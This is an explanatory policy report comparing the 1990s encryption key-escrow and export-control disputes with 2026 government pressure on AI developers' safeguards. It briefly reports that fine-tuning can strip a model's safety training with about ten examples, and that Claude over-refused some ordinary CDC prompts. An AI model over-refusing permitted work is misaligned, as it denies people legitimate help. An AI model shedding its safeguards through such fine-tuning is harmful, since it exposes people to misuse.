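# How Governments Sought Access to Encryption After Key Escrow Failed, and What That Suggests for AI Safeguards

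## What was key escrow, and why was it rejected?

In the 1990s the United States government asked manufacturers to design their products so that it could read encrypted messages, and most refused. Its agencies then sought the same access through export rules, technical standards, secret deals, legal orders, purchasing and hacking. This report covers how far each route got and whether a government could use it again to weaken the limits that AI developers place on their models.

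### Encryption and keys

Encryption combines readable text with a secret value, called the key, to produce text that makes no sense to anyone without the right key to restore it (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History*, 2015). The scrambling method, called a cipher or algorithm, can be public if it is a good one, because only the key has to be secret. An eavesdropper who knows the method but lacks the key has to try keys until one produces readable text.

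A key is a number written in bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In the early 1990s, American companies could freely export encryption with keys of roughly 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own civilian cipher, used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many. In exchange for access, the government offered the public 80-bit keys, which have nearly 17 million times as many possible values as DES keys.

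For most of the twentieth century, governments had a near-monopoly on strong encryption. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met set up a secure channel. In the 1980s, companies with networked computers wanted encryption too. In 1991, Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let anyone willing to learn it encrypt their email.

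Police and intelligence agencies objected to strong encryption for different reasons. American police could tap telephones with a court's permission under a 1968 law, but a tap on an encrypted line would pick up only noise. A classified 1992 FBI report, quoted in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, warned of an "electronic sanctuary" for criminals and argued for banning any cryptography that police could not decrypt in real time. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also helps to secure American systems, worried more about strong American encryption products spreading abroad.

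According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the Clinton administration saw three choices. It could do nothing and lose the use of wiretaps, promote weak encryption and leave everyone exposed, or promote strong encryption while keeping a copy of every key. It chose the third and called it key escrow, after the practice of leaving a deed or money with a trusted third party until someone meets agreed conditions.

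### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that sat between a phone's handset and base and encrypted calls with DES. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government feared criminals would buy it, and that the NSA hurriedly drew up a replacement with a wiretap feature. The NSA had already been developing the underlying technology for some years under the name Capstone. On 16 April 1993 the administration announced the replacement, the Clipper chip. In *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the White House directed the Attorney General to ask manufacturers to install the chip, and promised not to hide the government's access from the public. Clipper was therefore a publicly disclosed backdoor that users could not close.

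The chip encrypted with Skipjack, an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. A panel of outside experts with security clearances examined the cipher and found no shortcut for breaking it. They estimated that if the price of computing halved every eighteen months, it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as breaking DES did then, because Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the government's civilian encryption standards, explained in its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the secrecy also protected the escrow system, since anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that used Skipjack without escrow. Skipjack could therefore be used only in tamper-resistant hardware, not in software.

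A company called Mykotronx programmed each chip at the factory with a serial number, a "unit key" unique to that chip, and a "family key" shared by all the chips. The unit key was made by combining two 80-bit components, and each of two escrow agents kept one. An agent with only one component could learn nothing about the unit key, because the other component could be any 80-bit number. In the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury as the agents.

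When two people made a secure call, their phones first agreed on a session key, a fresh 80-bit number for that call. The chip then produced a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which travelled with the call. It was 128 bits long and held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted under the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from the other data so that the receiver could detect a faulty or altered field. The chip encrypted the whole package once more under the family key. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF that passed its check. An agency listening in would then proceed as follows:

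1. Record the call and its LEAF, with a court's authorisation for the wiretap.
2. Decrypt the LEAF with the family key, which reveals the serial number and the still-encrypted session key.
3. Take the serial number and proof of the authorisation to both escrow agents, who each release one component of the unit key.
4. Combine the components, use the resulting unit key to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

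A single unit key decrypted both sides of a conversation, and it never changed. An industry commenter pointed out to NIST that whoever obtained a device's unit key could read everything the device had encrypted or ever would. NIST replied that administrative controls on the use of unit keys were outside the standard's scope, and that later designs could add technical controls. It estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

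No law obliged anyone to use Clipper, so the government tried to create a market for it. The Justice Department committed to buying several thousand of the devices with money from forfeited assets. Blaze writes that to persuade AT&T to replace DES with Clipper, the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new phones, which sold for over $1,000 each, and that AT&T recalled the DES version. If enough people bought Clipper phones, prices would fall, other makers would follow, and criminals, like everyone else, would buy escrowed encryption because it was what shops sold. Sales fell far short of that. By early 1996, according to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units across four versions of the phone, two of which had no escrow at all. The version that contained only Clipper sold mostly to government customers.

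### Blaze's attack

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what stopped a user from using the cipher without the escrow. To his surprise, the NSA gave him a prototype (a plug-in computer card that did the same job as Clipper) and agreed that he could publish. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) found that enforcement depended entirely on the 16-bit checksum.

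The receiving chip held the session key and the family key but not the sender's unit key, so it could not confirm that the encrypted session key inside the LEAF was the real one. It could only test whether the checksum was correct. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Without knowing the family key or how the checksum worked, the user could feed random strings to his own card, which ran the same test, and send the first one it accepted.

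Each trial took 38 milliseconds on the prototype, so an average search took about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working in parallel would cut that to under 45 seconds. The recipient's unmodified device would accept the forged LEAF and decrypt the message, which would still have Skipjack's full protection. A wiretapper who decrypted the LEAF would find a valid checksum beside a random serial number and a random session key, and so could learn nothing from the escrow agents. Evading escrow was even easier if both users were willing to cheat. They didn't have to send a LEAF, because the recipient's software could generate one locally and pass it to the card.

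People immediately disagreed about how much this mattered. Blaze himself said that 42 minutes was far too long to wait for a phone call to connect, and he thought phone calls were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. The delay was tolerable for email and almost unnoticeable for stored files; Blaze built a file-encryption program that ran the search in the background. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who had served on the Skipjack panel and supported the plan, told The New York Times (1994) that the flaw did not undermine Clipper. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, the government's reply, argued that the attack did not weaken users' own security, and that anyone who wanted to evade a wiretap would choose a simpler method, such as buying a device without escrow or encrypting the message a second time.

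That defence is correct, but it also damages the case for escrow. If evasion was always that simple, escrow could only catch people who did not think to evade it, so its usefulness depended on Clipper becoming so common that hardly anyone thought to.

The flaw was repairable. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the search on a single card from 42 minutes to about five years. The LEAF had no spare room, so the designers would have had to either enlarge the LEAF and re-engineer the equipment around it, or leave out 16 bits of the session key and have the wiretapper find them by trial. Blaze understood that the NSA planned to build countermeasures into later devices.

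### Key recovery and the two reports

By then the plan had little support. NIST had invited comments in 1993 and received 320, and nearly all of those from industry and individuals opposed it. The response was less spontaneous than that count suggests, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments. In a CNN/Time poll of March 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip, which is better evidence of public opinion. The administration had already adopted the standard for voluntary use that February, despite the opposing comments, and then spent three years looking for a softer version.

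The first attempt moved escrow from hardware into software. Under draft criteria of November 1995, companies could export software with keys of up to 64 bits if agents certified by the US or certain foreign governments held copies of the keys. The criteria required that the software not work until the user had deposited a key, and that it not exchange messages with any product whose escrow feature had been disabled. In July 1996 the administration proposed that "trusted private sector parties" hold the keys, and it now preferred the term "key recovery". Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's encryption committee, told Jarvis and Martin that officials tried to market this to customers as protection against losing their own keys. In October Vice President Al Gore added an export incentive. For two years, companies that committed to building key recovery could export 56-bit products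 under licences renewable every six months.

Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined, though it is doubtful how many sincerely supported it. Jim Bidzos, the head of the encryption company RSA and a member of the alliance, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to everyone's personal and professional lives.

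The first of two expert reports from this period came from the National Research Council, at Congress's request. The panel was hard to dismiss as naive about intelligence, since 13 of its 16 members had security clearances, and Nextgov's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996) noted that one was a retired deputy director of the NSA. The Council concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, that no law should bar any form of it within the United States, and that policy should follow the market where it could. It thought a ban on unescrowed encryption would be largely unenforceable, because users could encrypt their data before it reached an escrowed device. It also held that security products built on secret algorithms risk losing public confidence, as Clipper had.

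The National Research Council did not reject escrow outright, though. Its recommendations called for the government to explore escrow for its own uses, to learn how the system might operate. They also called for export controls to be relaxed but not eliminated, and for criminals' communications to remain available to police "as authorized by law".

The second report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, appeared in May 1997. Leading cryptographers wrote it, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a group with industry funding, coordinated the work. The cryptographers set civil liberties aside and asked whether anyone could build such a system safely. They concluded that it would mean substantial sacrifices in security and much higher costs for users, and that the required infrastructure was far beyond the field's experience and competence. Jim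 Dempsey, who worked for the center, says the report stopped the government from claiming that it knew what it was doing and deserved trust.

### Why it failed

Accounts disagree about why key escrow failed. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end. But he thinks escrow would have failed however well the chip worked, because a database of everyone's keys was an irresistible target and Clipper required special hardware just as software was becoming able to encrypt data for almost nothing.

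Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants in early 2021, from the NSA, the White House, the Commerce Department, industry and the campaign groups, and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign sales was the deciding factor in escrow's defeat. Industry argued that no foreign customer would buy a product if the US government held the keys, that foreign firms would take the sales, and that America would lose both the market and the intelligence. A 1993 industry survey had counted 143 foreign encryption products on sale and 133 American ones. In 1997 the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, declined to endorse escrow and the European Commission rejected it, which ended hopes for an international scheme that would have put all sellers in the same position. McConnell called industry the strongest voice and the biggest factor. Denning, who had championed Clipper, gave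 industry perhaps the highest role.

Only Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, clearly disagreed that industry was a big influence. He credited public anger about privacy and court rulings against the export rules, one of which had found that computer code is a form of protected speech. McConnell's recollection casts doubt on the role of the rulings, since he says the court cases never came up as material in the policy papers that went to the President. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when Clipper appeared, thought privacy groups would probably have lost on their own, but that they usually win when they join with Silicon Valley.

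Eleven interviews conducted a quarter of a century later are limited evidence that industry defeated key escrow, and some of the interviewees who credited industry had worked for it. Still, that explanation fits the dates better than the others do. Blaze published his attack in 1994, but the policy lasted until late 1997. The attack can help explain why the chip failed, but hardly why key recovery did, since key recovery did not use the LEAF. Because the scheme was voluntary, manufacturers could defeat it by not building it. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said that everyone understood this.

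It is less clear that companies were right to say escrow would lose them foreign sales. Baker thinks a version might have worked if, for example, Turkish agents had held the keys to products sold in Turkey. He also thinks nobody examined the companies' claim closely because nobody would have trusted the NSA's market research over Microsoft's. The interviews show that officials believed the claim, but they cannot establish how many sales would have been lost. The explanations for escrow's rejection are also compatible, since cryptographers and privacy groups supplied many of the reasons a foreign buyer might distrust the product.

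### What was left standing

Key escrow failed as a system in which the government, or someone it approved, kept a copy of every key in advance. But the government still wanted to be able to read messages when the law allowed it, and many opponents of escrow did not dispute that aim. The National Research Council thought it legitimate, and even Bidzos told Jarvis and Martin that he had always felt the capability should be there.

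For some time, the police managed well enough without escrow. Blaze notes that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 reported wiretaps, and it never kept them from the evidence. His explanation is that a message has to be readable somewhere, usually on a computer at one end, and investigators had learned to look there. Baker nevertheless argues that the NSA's warnings were right and that the harm from mass-market unbreakable encryption is only now arriving.

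Jarvis and Martin and Kehl and colleagues between them record most of the later routes to the same end, and the National Research Council adds the purchasing:

- 1994, legislation: Congress required telephone carriers to keep their networks open to wiretaps, but exempted encryption that customers applied themselves.
- 1995, purchasing: the NSA sought 750,000 escrow-equipped security cards, intended for a Defense Department messaging network.
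- 1996, export rules: Gore's offer tied licences for stronger encryption to work on key recovery; the government dropped nearly all limits on retail products in 1999.
- About 2000, secret deals: the NSA began the effort later known as Bullrun, which included getting weaknesses into commercial products.
- 2007, company data: the NSA's PRISM programme began collecting users' messages and files from large internet companies.
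- 2013, standards: the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had engineered a flaw in Dual EC, a published standard for generating random numbers.
- 2016, legal orders: the FBI went to court to make Apple help it unlock a terrorist's iPhone.
- 2016, hacking: the FBI dropped that case after a third party reportedly got into the phone through a technical vulnerability.

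## Which AI safety restrictions are at stake, and how far do they resemble encryption?

A commercial AI model usually has four layers of safeguards: a usage policy, rules on who gets access, filters, and refusals that the model learned in training. A state that wants to remove one has different options for each, because the layers differ in who can change them, how quickly they can be changed, and how easily outsiders would notice.

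### The four layers

A usage policy is the part of a contract that restricts what customers may do with a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generally forbids surveillance, breaking into computer networks and designing weapons, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), which free-speech and civil-liberties groups filed in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Its policy for American military customers was looser. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the same lawsuit, records that this policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described the policy as purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot see what the military does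 with the model.

Access rules determine who can have a model. Anthropic built a variant called Claude Gov for national security users, and in April 2026 it announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. If a model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can cut off a customer at once, but it loses that power when it hands over a copy. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it.

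Filters are software around the model that blocks certain requests or answers. They are the easiest technical layer to change because changing them doesn't require retraining the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the equivalent software only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

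The last layer is in the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic trains Claude to check its own answers against a set of written principles, and some refusals, such as those for child exploitation material, are meant to hold whatever the user says. Changing a trained refusal takes more training, but sometimes very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for under $0.20. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt its models, so they didn't need to hold the weights. Replacing an installed Claude model takes far longer, because Anthropic has to train a new one, which the military and its cloud providers then test before approving it.

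| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Could an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer, or the developer and a customer who negotiate their own terms | As soon as they agree on the wording | Yes, if the policy is public; private terms can stay private |
| Access rules | The developer, or a government by order | At once for a hosted model; never for a copy already handed over | A customer who loses access will notice; few would notice a quiet grant to someone else |
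| Filters | Whoever runs the software around the model | Quickly, without retraining | Users can test their own version but not another customer's |
| Trained refusals | The developer, anyone who holds the weights, and some customers with fine-tuning access | Minutes or hours to strip out; much longer to train and approve a new model | Testing will show a general change, but may miss one that only an unusual prompt brings out |

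Governments also worry about hidden changes. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports the government's fear that Claude might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". In the 1990s companies distrusted Clipper partly because the NSA kept its cipher secret. The Pentagon was in a similar position with Claude, which it was asked to trust but could not fully inspect. But the military's evaluators do test each new model, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with a baseline and with human answers. The district court noted that the government had not explained in its record why such tests would miss hidden biases.

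### Where the comparison with encryption holds

With both encryption and AI restrictions, a private company's design choice blocks something a state wants. Wiretappers would have heard only noise from calls made with AT&T's 1992 phone device. Similarly, when a model refuses a task, an official doesn't get the analysis or plan they requested. This can happen even when the company isn't hostile to the state. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other partners to fix the problem.

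The CDC got an exception, and the classic objection to exceptions is that they spread. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) applies this objection to AI, arguing that changing a product's safety architecture for one powerful user creates vulnerabilities for all users. This was true of Clipper, since every buyer got the same escrowed chip, but it is less convincing for AI because a developer can loosen the restrictions on one copy of a model without changing the others. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov on looser terms since March 2025, and the factual section of the court's order gives no sign that this weakened the commercial version.

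An AI exception can still spread indirectly. Someone could steal the weights of the less restricted copy. When one supplier makes a concession, the buyer also comes to expect it from the others. When Anthropic held out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told its executives that his other vendors had never raised such concerns.

A refusal also invites indirect pressure, as it did after key escrow. When Anthropic would not drop its last two limits on military use, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier's products from government systems. Lee and colleagues write that the government also invoked the Defense Production Act, which it could use to compel a company to supply the government, but the court's order records only a threat to invoke it.

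### Where it breaks down

A company that provides well-made encryption cannot read its customers' messages, and it can truthfully say so when police ask for them. An AI developer asked to remove a restriction cannot say the same, because it can always retrain its model or rewrite its filters. It can only refuse, which is a much weaker position because the government then only has to get the developer to change its mind.

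The state's role also differs. A wiretapper listens to other people's conversations, whereas the Pentagon wanted to use Claude. As a paying customer, it can reasonably complain about a product that won't do the job or whose maker might object partway through. Clipper phones weakened their buyers' own security, which is why manufacturers feared for their foreign sales. A government that buys a less restricted model gives up little of its own security. The people with the most to lose, such as those it might put under surveillance, are not customers, so they can't press for restrictions by refusing to buy. Market pressure, which worked against the government in the 1990s, may therefore help it now. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, predicts that if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get unconstrained AI from someone else.

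Encryption is also public mathematics. Anyone with a published cipher and some skill could write a program that used it, so there was no single company for the government to lean on. A hosted model has one point of control, and an order to its developer reaches every user at once. (Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are much closer to published ciphers in this respect.)

Finally, a government may want an AI safeguard to be stronger, whereas in the escrow fight it wanted a way past the protection. It may want fewer people to have a model, as the US government did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks.

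### Two readings of the history

People can therefore draw opposite lessons from the encryption disputes. Lee and colleagues favour a reading in which the government weakens safety. They compare a demand to lift safeguards to key escrow, because the state wants an engineer to remove a protection and the engineer says that this is unsafe. One can also compare state limits on releasing models to the old encryption export rules, because officials are again trying to contain something that spreads as easily as software. In that reading, the government takes safety too far.

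In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He finds that AI and encryption are both non-physical products that need computing hardware, and that both have commercial and military uses. But he also finds that encryption began in government and found commercial uses later, and that the national security risks from its spread were probably smaller than the risks people now consider for AI.

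Vermeer's main lesson is about agreement. In the 1970s the NSA tried to use arms export regulations against academic cryptographers, and Congress responded with hearings. In 1979 the agency instead joined the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education in talks with academics. They agreed that some security review of research was legitimate and agreed on limits to that review. The arrangement worked for a while, then broke down as commercial demand grew and companies felt excluded from decisions.

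This supports the key escrow reading up to a point. The Pentagon, too, once accepted the limits it later attacked. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two disputed restrictions in force. But Vermeer writes about how states control the spread of a technology, and he does not consider a state as a dissatisfied customer. A version with fewer restrictions for the government's own staff is more like a custom product than like escrow, which built government access into products the public used. A demand to change the version everyone else uses, for instance so that it reported on its users or behaved differently for officials, would be closer to escrow.

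His findings bear more directly on the export reading. He calls encryption a cautionary tale and warns policymakers against schemes that depend heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He concludes that export controls very likely slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users got it anyway, and that there is some evidence American software companies lost business.

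Whether the warning applies depends on the model. In one of Vermeer's scenarios, dangerous AI needs great resources and hardware that a state can monitor, and he thinks nuclear controls are a better guide. In another, almost anyone can build it, and aggressive controls could backfire as they did with encryption. He would then look to the way biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering. In 2026 each scenario fits part of the market. The most capable models need enormous computing power, and a government can find the developer of any that are hosted. But Gomes counts more than two million public models on the website Hugging Face by 2025, and people can run compressed versions of some on ordinary computers. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards unsupervised ones. So the export reading is persuasive for weights that are already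 public and much less so for a hosted frontier model. A larger danger would also justify a more burdensome control, and Vermeer's comparison supports the state's case on this point.

The two readings are compatible, and the events of 2026 give some support to both. The same administration pressed for fewer limits on its own use of AI and tighter limits on who else could have it. In both cases it substituted its own judgement for the developer's.

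### Who should decide?

There is a strong case for letting the government decide how it uses AI, at least for military and police work. Elected officials answer to voters for how they use force, and company executives do not. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the Pentagon's threats extreme, but he says nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. Anyone who supports a company's veto today also has to accept one from a company they dislike. Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine a different president in 2029. If xAI, Elon Musk's company, refused to let its models support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, that president should be able to drop it.

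Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Lawfare quotes him as saying that no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar view when his company signed its own Pentagon contract. *AI vs. the pentagon* (jasmi.news, 2026) reports that he thought a democratically elected government should define ethical use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded much of this, writing that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

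Part of the argument is practical, because somebody has to interpret the limits. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, points out that words like "autonomous" and "defensive" have no settled meaning. It is unclear, for example, whether protecting an asset during an attack counts as defensive. If the supplier decides, it gains a say in operations even if it never wanted one. Michael stated in the lawsuit that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The court found no evidence that the company wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a commander who had to make that call would still be asking a private company for permission.

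Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, which quotes Luckey, argues more bluntly that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested it might, no state will let a private company control it independently. The company would have to accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it. This prediction may be right, but it does little to show that the government's actions would be legitimate, because a dictatorship would act the same way.

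The best reply to Michael is that elected governments should decide, but Congress, whose laws he appealed to, has passed little on military AI. Rozenshtein finds some reporting requirements and governance structures, but no substantive rules on which uses the military may pursue. Officials make most of the choices in negotiations with suppliers, which another article in Lawfare calls "regulation by contract". A promise to use AI only lawfully protects people only as far as the law does. Amodei's example is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. No law clearly forbids a system that assembles those records into a picture of someone's life, though no legislature has voted for one.

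Elections are also a poor check on a secret arrangement between an agency and a developer, because voters can't see it. Even a specialist judge can struggle to oversee secret programmes. FIRE et al. cite a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees some national security surveillance. He admitted in redacted opinions that he had trouble getting full accounts of the programmes before him and checking that the government had complied. Winning an election doesn't entitle officials to punish a company for disagreeing, either. The district court held that the military is free to choose another supplier, but that the wider measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for its speech.

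The brief from FIRE et al. goes further. It treats safeguards as expression, so the government can no more strip them from a model than tell a newspaper what to print. It also cites a scholar who suggests that requiring developers to train on particular principles could be compelled speech. If courts accepted both arguments, Congress might be unable to either forbid safeguards or require them. That would leave the decision with companies, which is what the other side objects to. Congress could still restrict the government's own purchase and use of AI. Rozenshtein proposes that it specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, wants the executive to get congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

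Stratechery emphasizes power but reaches a similar conclusion, calling for new laws and stronger, accountable oversight. The argument from democracy is right that companies should not have the last word on military and police uses. That argument supports legislation or an open decision to buy elsewhere, but not pressure that voters never hear about and no judge can examine.

### Three tests

That conclusion suggests three questions to ask of any route by which a government tries to change a safeguard.

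**Is the route public?** Individual uses may have to stay secret, as wiretaps do, but people should be able to learn that the power exists and how far it reaches. Clipper passed this test because the White House announced it and NIST took comments. The NSA's later, secret effort to get weaknesses into commercial products failed it.

**Does it rest on clear legal authority?** A government can act publicly without showing that it has legal authority. President Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic on social media on 27 February 2026, but *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither announcement cited any. The 1968 wiretap law is a better model, because Congress specified what police could do and required them to ask a court first.

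**Can a court or legislature review it?** Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic but agrees that invoking national security should not end judicial review. Even when review is available, it can be limited. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September 2026, reasoning that it was the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology. It therefore matters how much the reviewer can see and whether it is willing to overrule the official.

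A route can pass all three tests and still be a mistake. The encryption export rules were public regulations that people challenged in court, but according to Vermeer, they still left American computer systems less secure.

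## How did export rules weaken encryption, and what have they done to AI models?

The rules did this damage even though anyone in the United States could legally buy and use encryption of any strength. Software companies sold worldwide, and many found it cheaper to sell one weak product everywhere than to maintain a strong one for Americans and a weak one for everyone else.

### Encryption as a munition

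Until late 1996, American law treated encryption as a weapon because soldiers, diplomats and spies had been almost its only users. It was on the US Munitions List, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell an encryption product abroad. Kehl and colleagues explain that officials based their decisions mainly on key length. They refused most applications to export software with keys of more than 40 bits, but were more lenient with products that protected financial data.

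The rules covered encryption tools, so an American could legally send an encrypted email to Paris but not the program that had encrypted it. Putting an encryption program on the internet also counted as an export, because foreigners could download it. The Justice Department investigated Philip Zimmermann for three years over PGP, even though the program had been posted only on American sites. In 1994 an engineer called Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk of the source code printed in it. The department said he could export the book freely, but the disk came under the arms rules.

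Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, since foreign targets who adopted it would be harder to spy on. The arithmetic shows why they cared so much about key length. Suppose a computer can test a billion keys a second:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 585 years |
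| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through. Extra machines shorten the search in proportion, so a thousand of these computers could try every 56-bit key in 20 hours. They would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, so nobody attacks a well-made 128-bit cipher by guessing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complained in 1997 that the government had set the export limit at the level the NSA could crack.

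### One version for everyone

Large firms such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate editions for foreign markets. They either removed the encryption or replaced it with a weaker form that became known as export-grade. Many other firms could not afford two editions, so they sold the export-grade one to Americans as well. The export rule therefore limited, in effect, what Americans could buy, though Congress had never voted for such a limit.

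Licensing also gave officials some influence over design. They could see what companies planned to sell, and they could more readily approve products that used an algorithm they liked. Kehl and colleagues suggest that officials might have favoured algorithms they already knew how to break, but they give no example.

### What a licence could buy

Companies needed the licences badly enough that the government could ask for something in return. One unusual bargain involved Lotus Notes, a program for office email and shared documents. The North American edition used 64-bit keys and the international edition 40-bit keys. In January 1996 Lotus announced a new international edition that also used 64-bit keys, but as a concession to the NSA, each encrypted message included 24 of the key's 64 bits, encrypted with the agency's public key. The NSA could decrypt those 24 bits and then had only 40 left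 to guess, which would take the computer described earlier 18 minutes. Anyone else had to guess all 64, which would take the same computer 585 years.

Foreign customers therefore got far better protection against criminals, but no more than before against the US government. Like Clipper's LEAF, the scheme sent the means of access with the message, but it needed no key database or escrow agents. Lotus had announced the backdoor, so customers could know about it, but they could not close it.

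Vice President Gore offered the whole industry a similar trade in October 1996, allowing companies to export 56-bit encryption if they committed to key recovery. Six weeks later an executive order moved commercial encryption off the Munitions List and put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing it. Privacy groups and companies generally welcomed this, but most products still needed a licence, with conditions attached.

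For two years the government had asked companies for a permanent means of access, through key recovery, in exchange for permission to export products with 56-bit keys, a length that was nearly obsolete. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost it less than $250,000. That September Gore dropped the key recovery condition and let companies export 56-bit products without a licence.

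### How the limits ended

Meanwhile, several people were challenging the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is speech and that the government cannot make people get a licence before they speak. A federal judge in California agreed with him in 1996, and in May 1999 an appeals panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one. Karn had brought a similar case in Washington, but the judge dismissed it.

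Bernstein's victory stopped being a precedent when the full appeals court decided to rehear the case, which set the panel's opinion aside. The government rewrote the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court, where it ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the export rules were constitutional. A different appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it left a lower court to decide whether the rules were constitutional.

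Political pressure changed the rules before the courts did. A bill to lift most of the limits had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. Researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in June 1999, and judged those products about as good as American ones on average. Even the President's advisory subcommittee on encryption recommended raising the limit to 128 bits. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove nearly all restrictions on retail products of any key length, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. They also allowed the export of publicly available source code, which settled the legal status of programs like PGP. Controls remained on sales to sanctioned countries and to foreign governments and armies.

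The economic cost of the rules is hard to estimate. The Economic Strategy Institute, which considered the controls indefensible, projected in 1998 that American companies would lose between $35 billion and $95 billion over the next five years, but the policy changed before anyone could check the forecast. The damage to security is easier to document, because some of it turned up fifteen years later.

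### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the web server first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s many servers offered an export-grade method so that they could talk to browsers sold outside the United States. Hardly anyone needed it after 2000, but many operators never switched it off. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this:

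1. The attacker gets between the user and the website, for instance on a public wireless network, and alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
2. The server still supports that method and replies with a 512-bit public key.
3. A browser with a certain bug accepts the weak key, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker works out the two prime numbers whose product forms the key, which takes a matter of hours, and can then read the user's traffic, including passwords.

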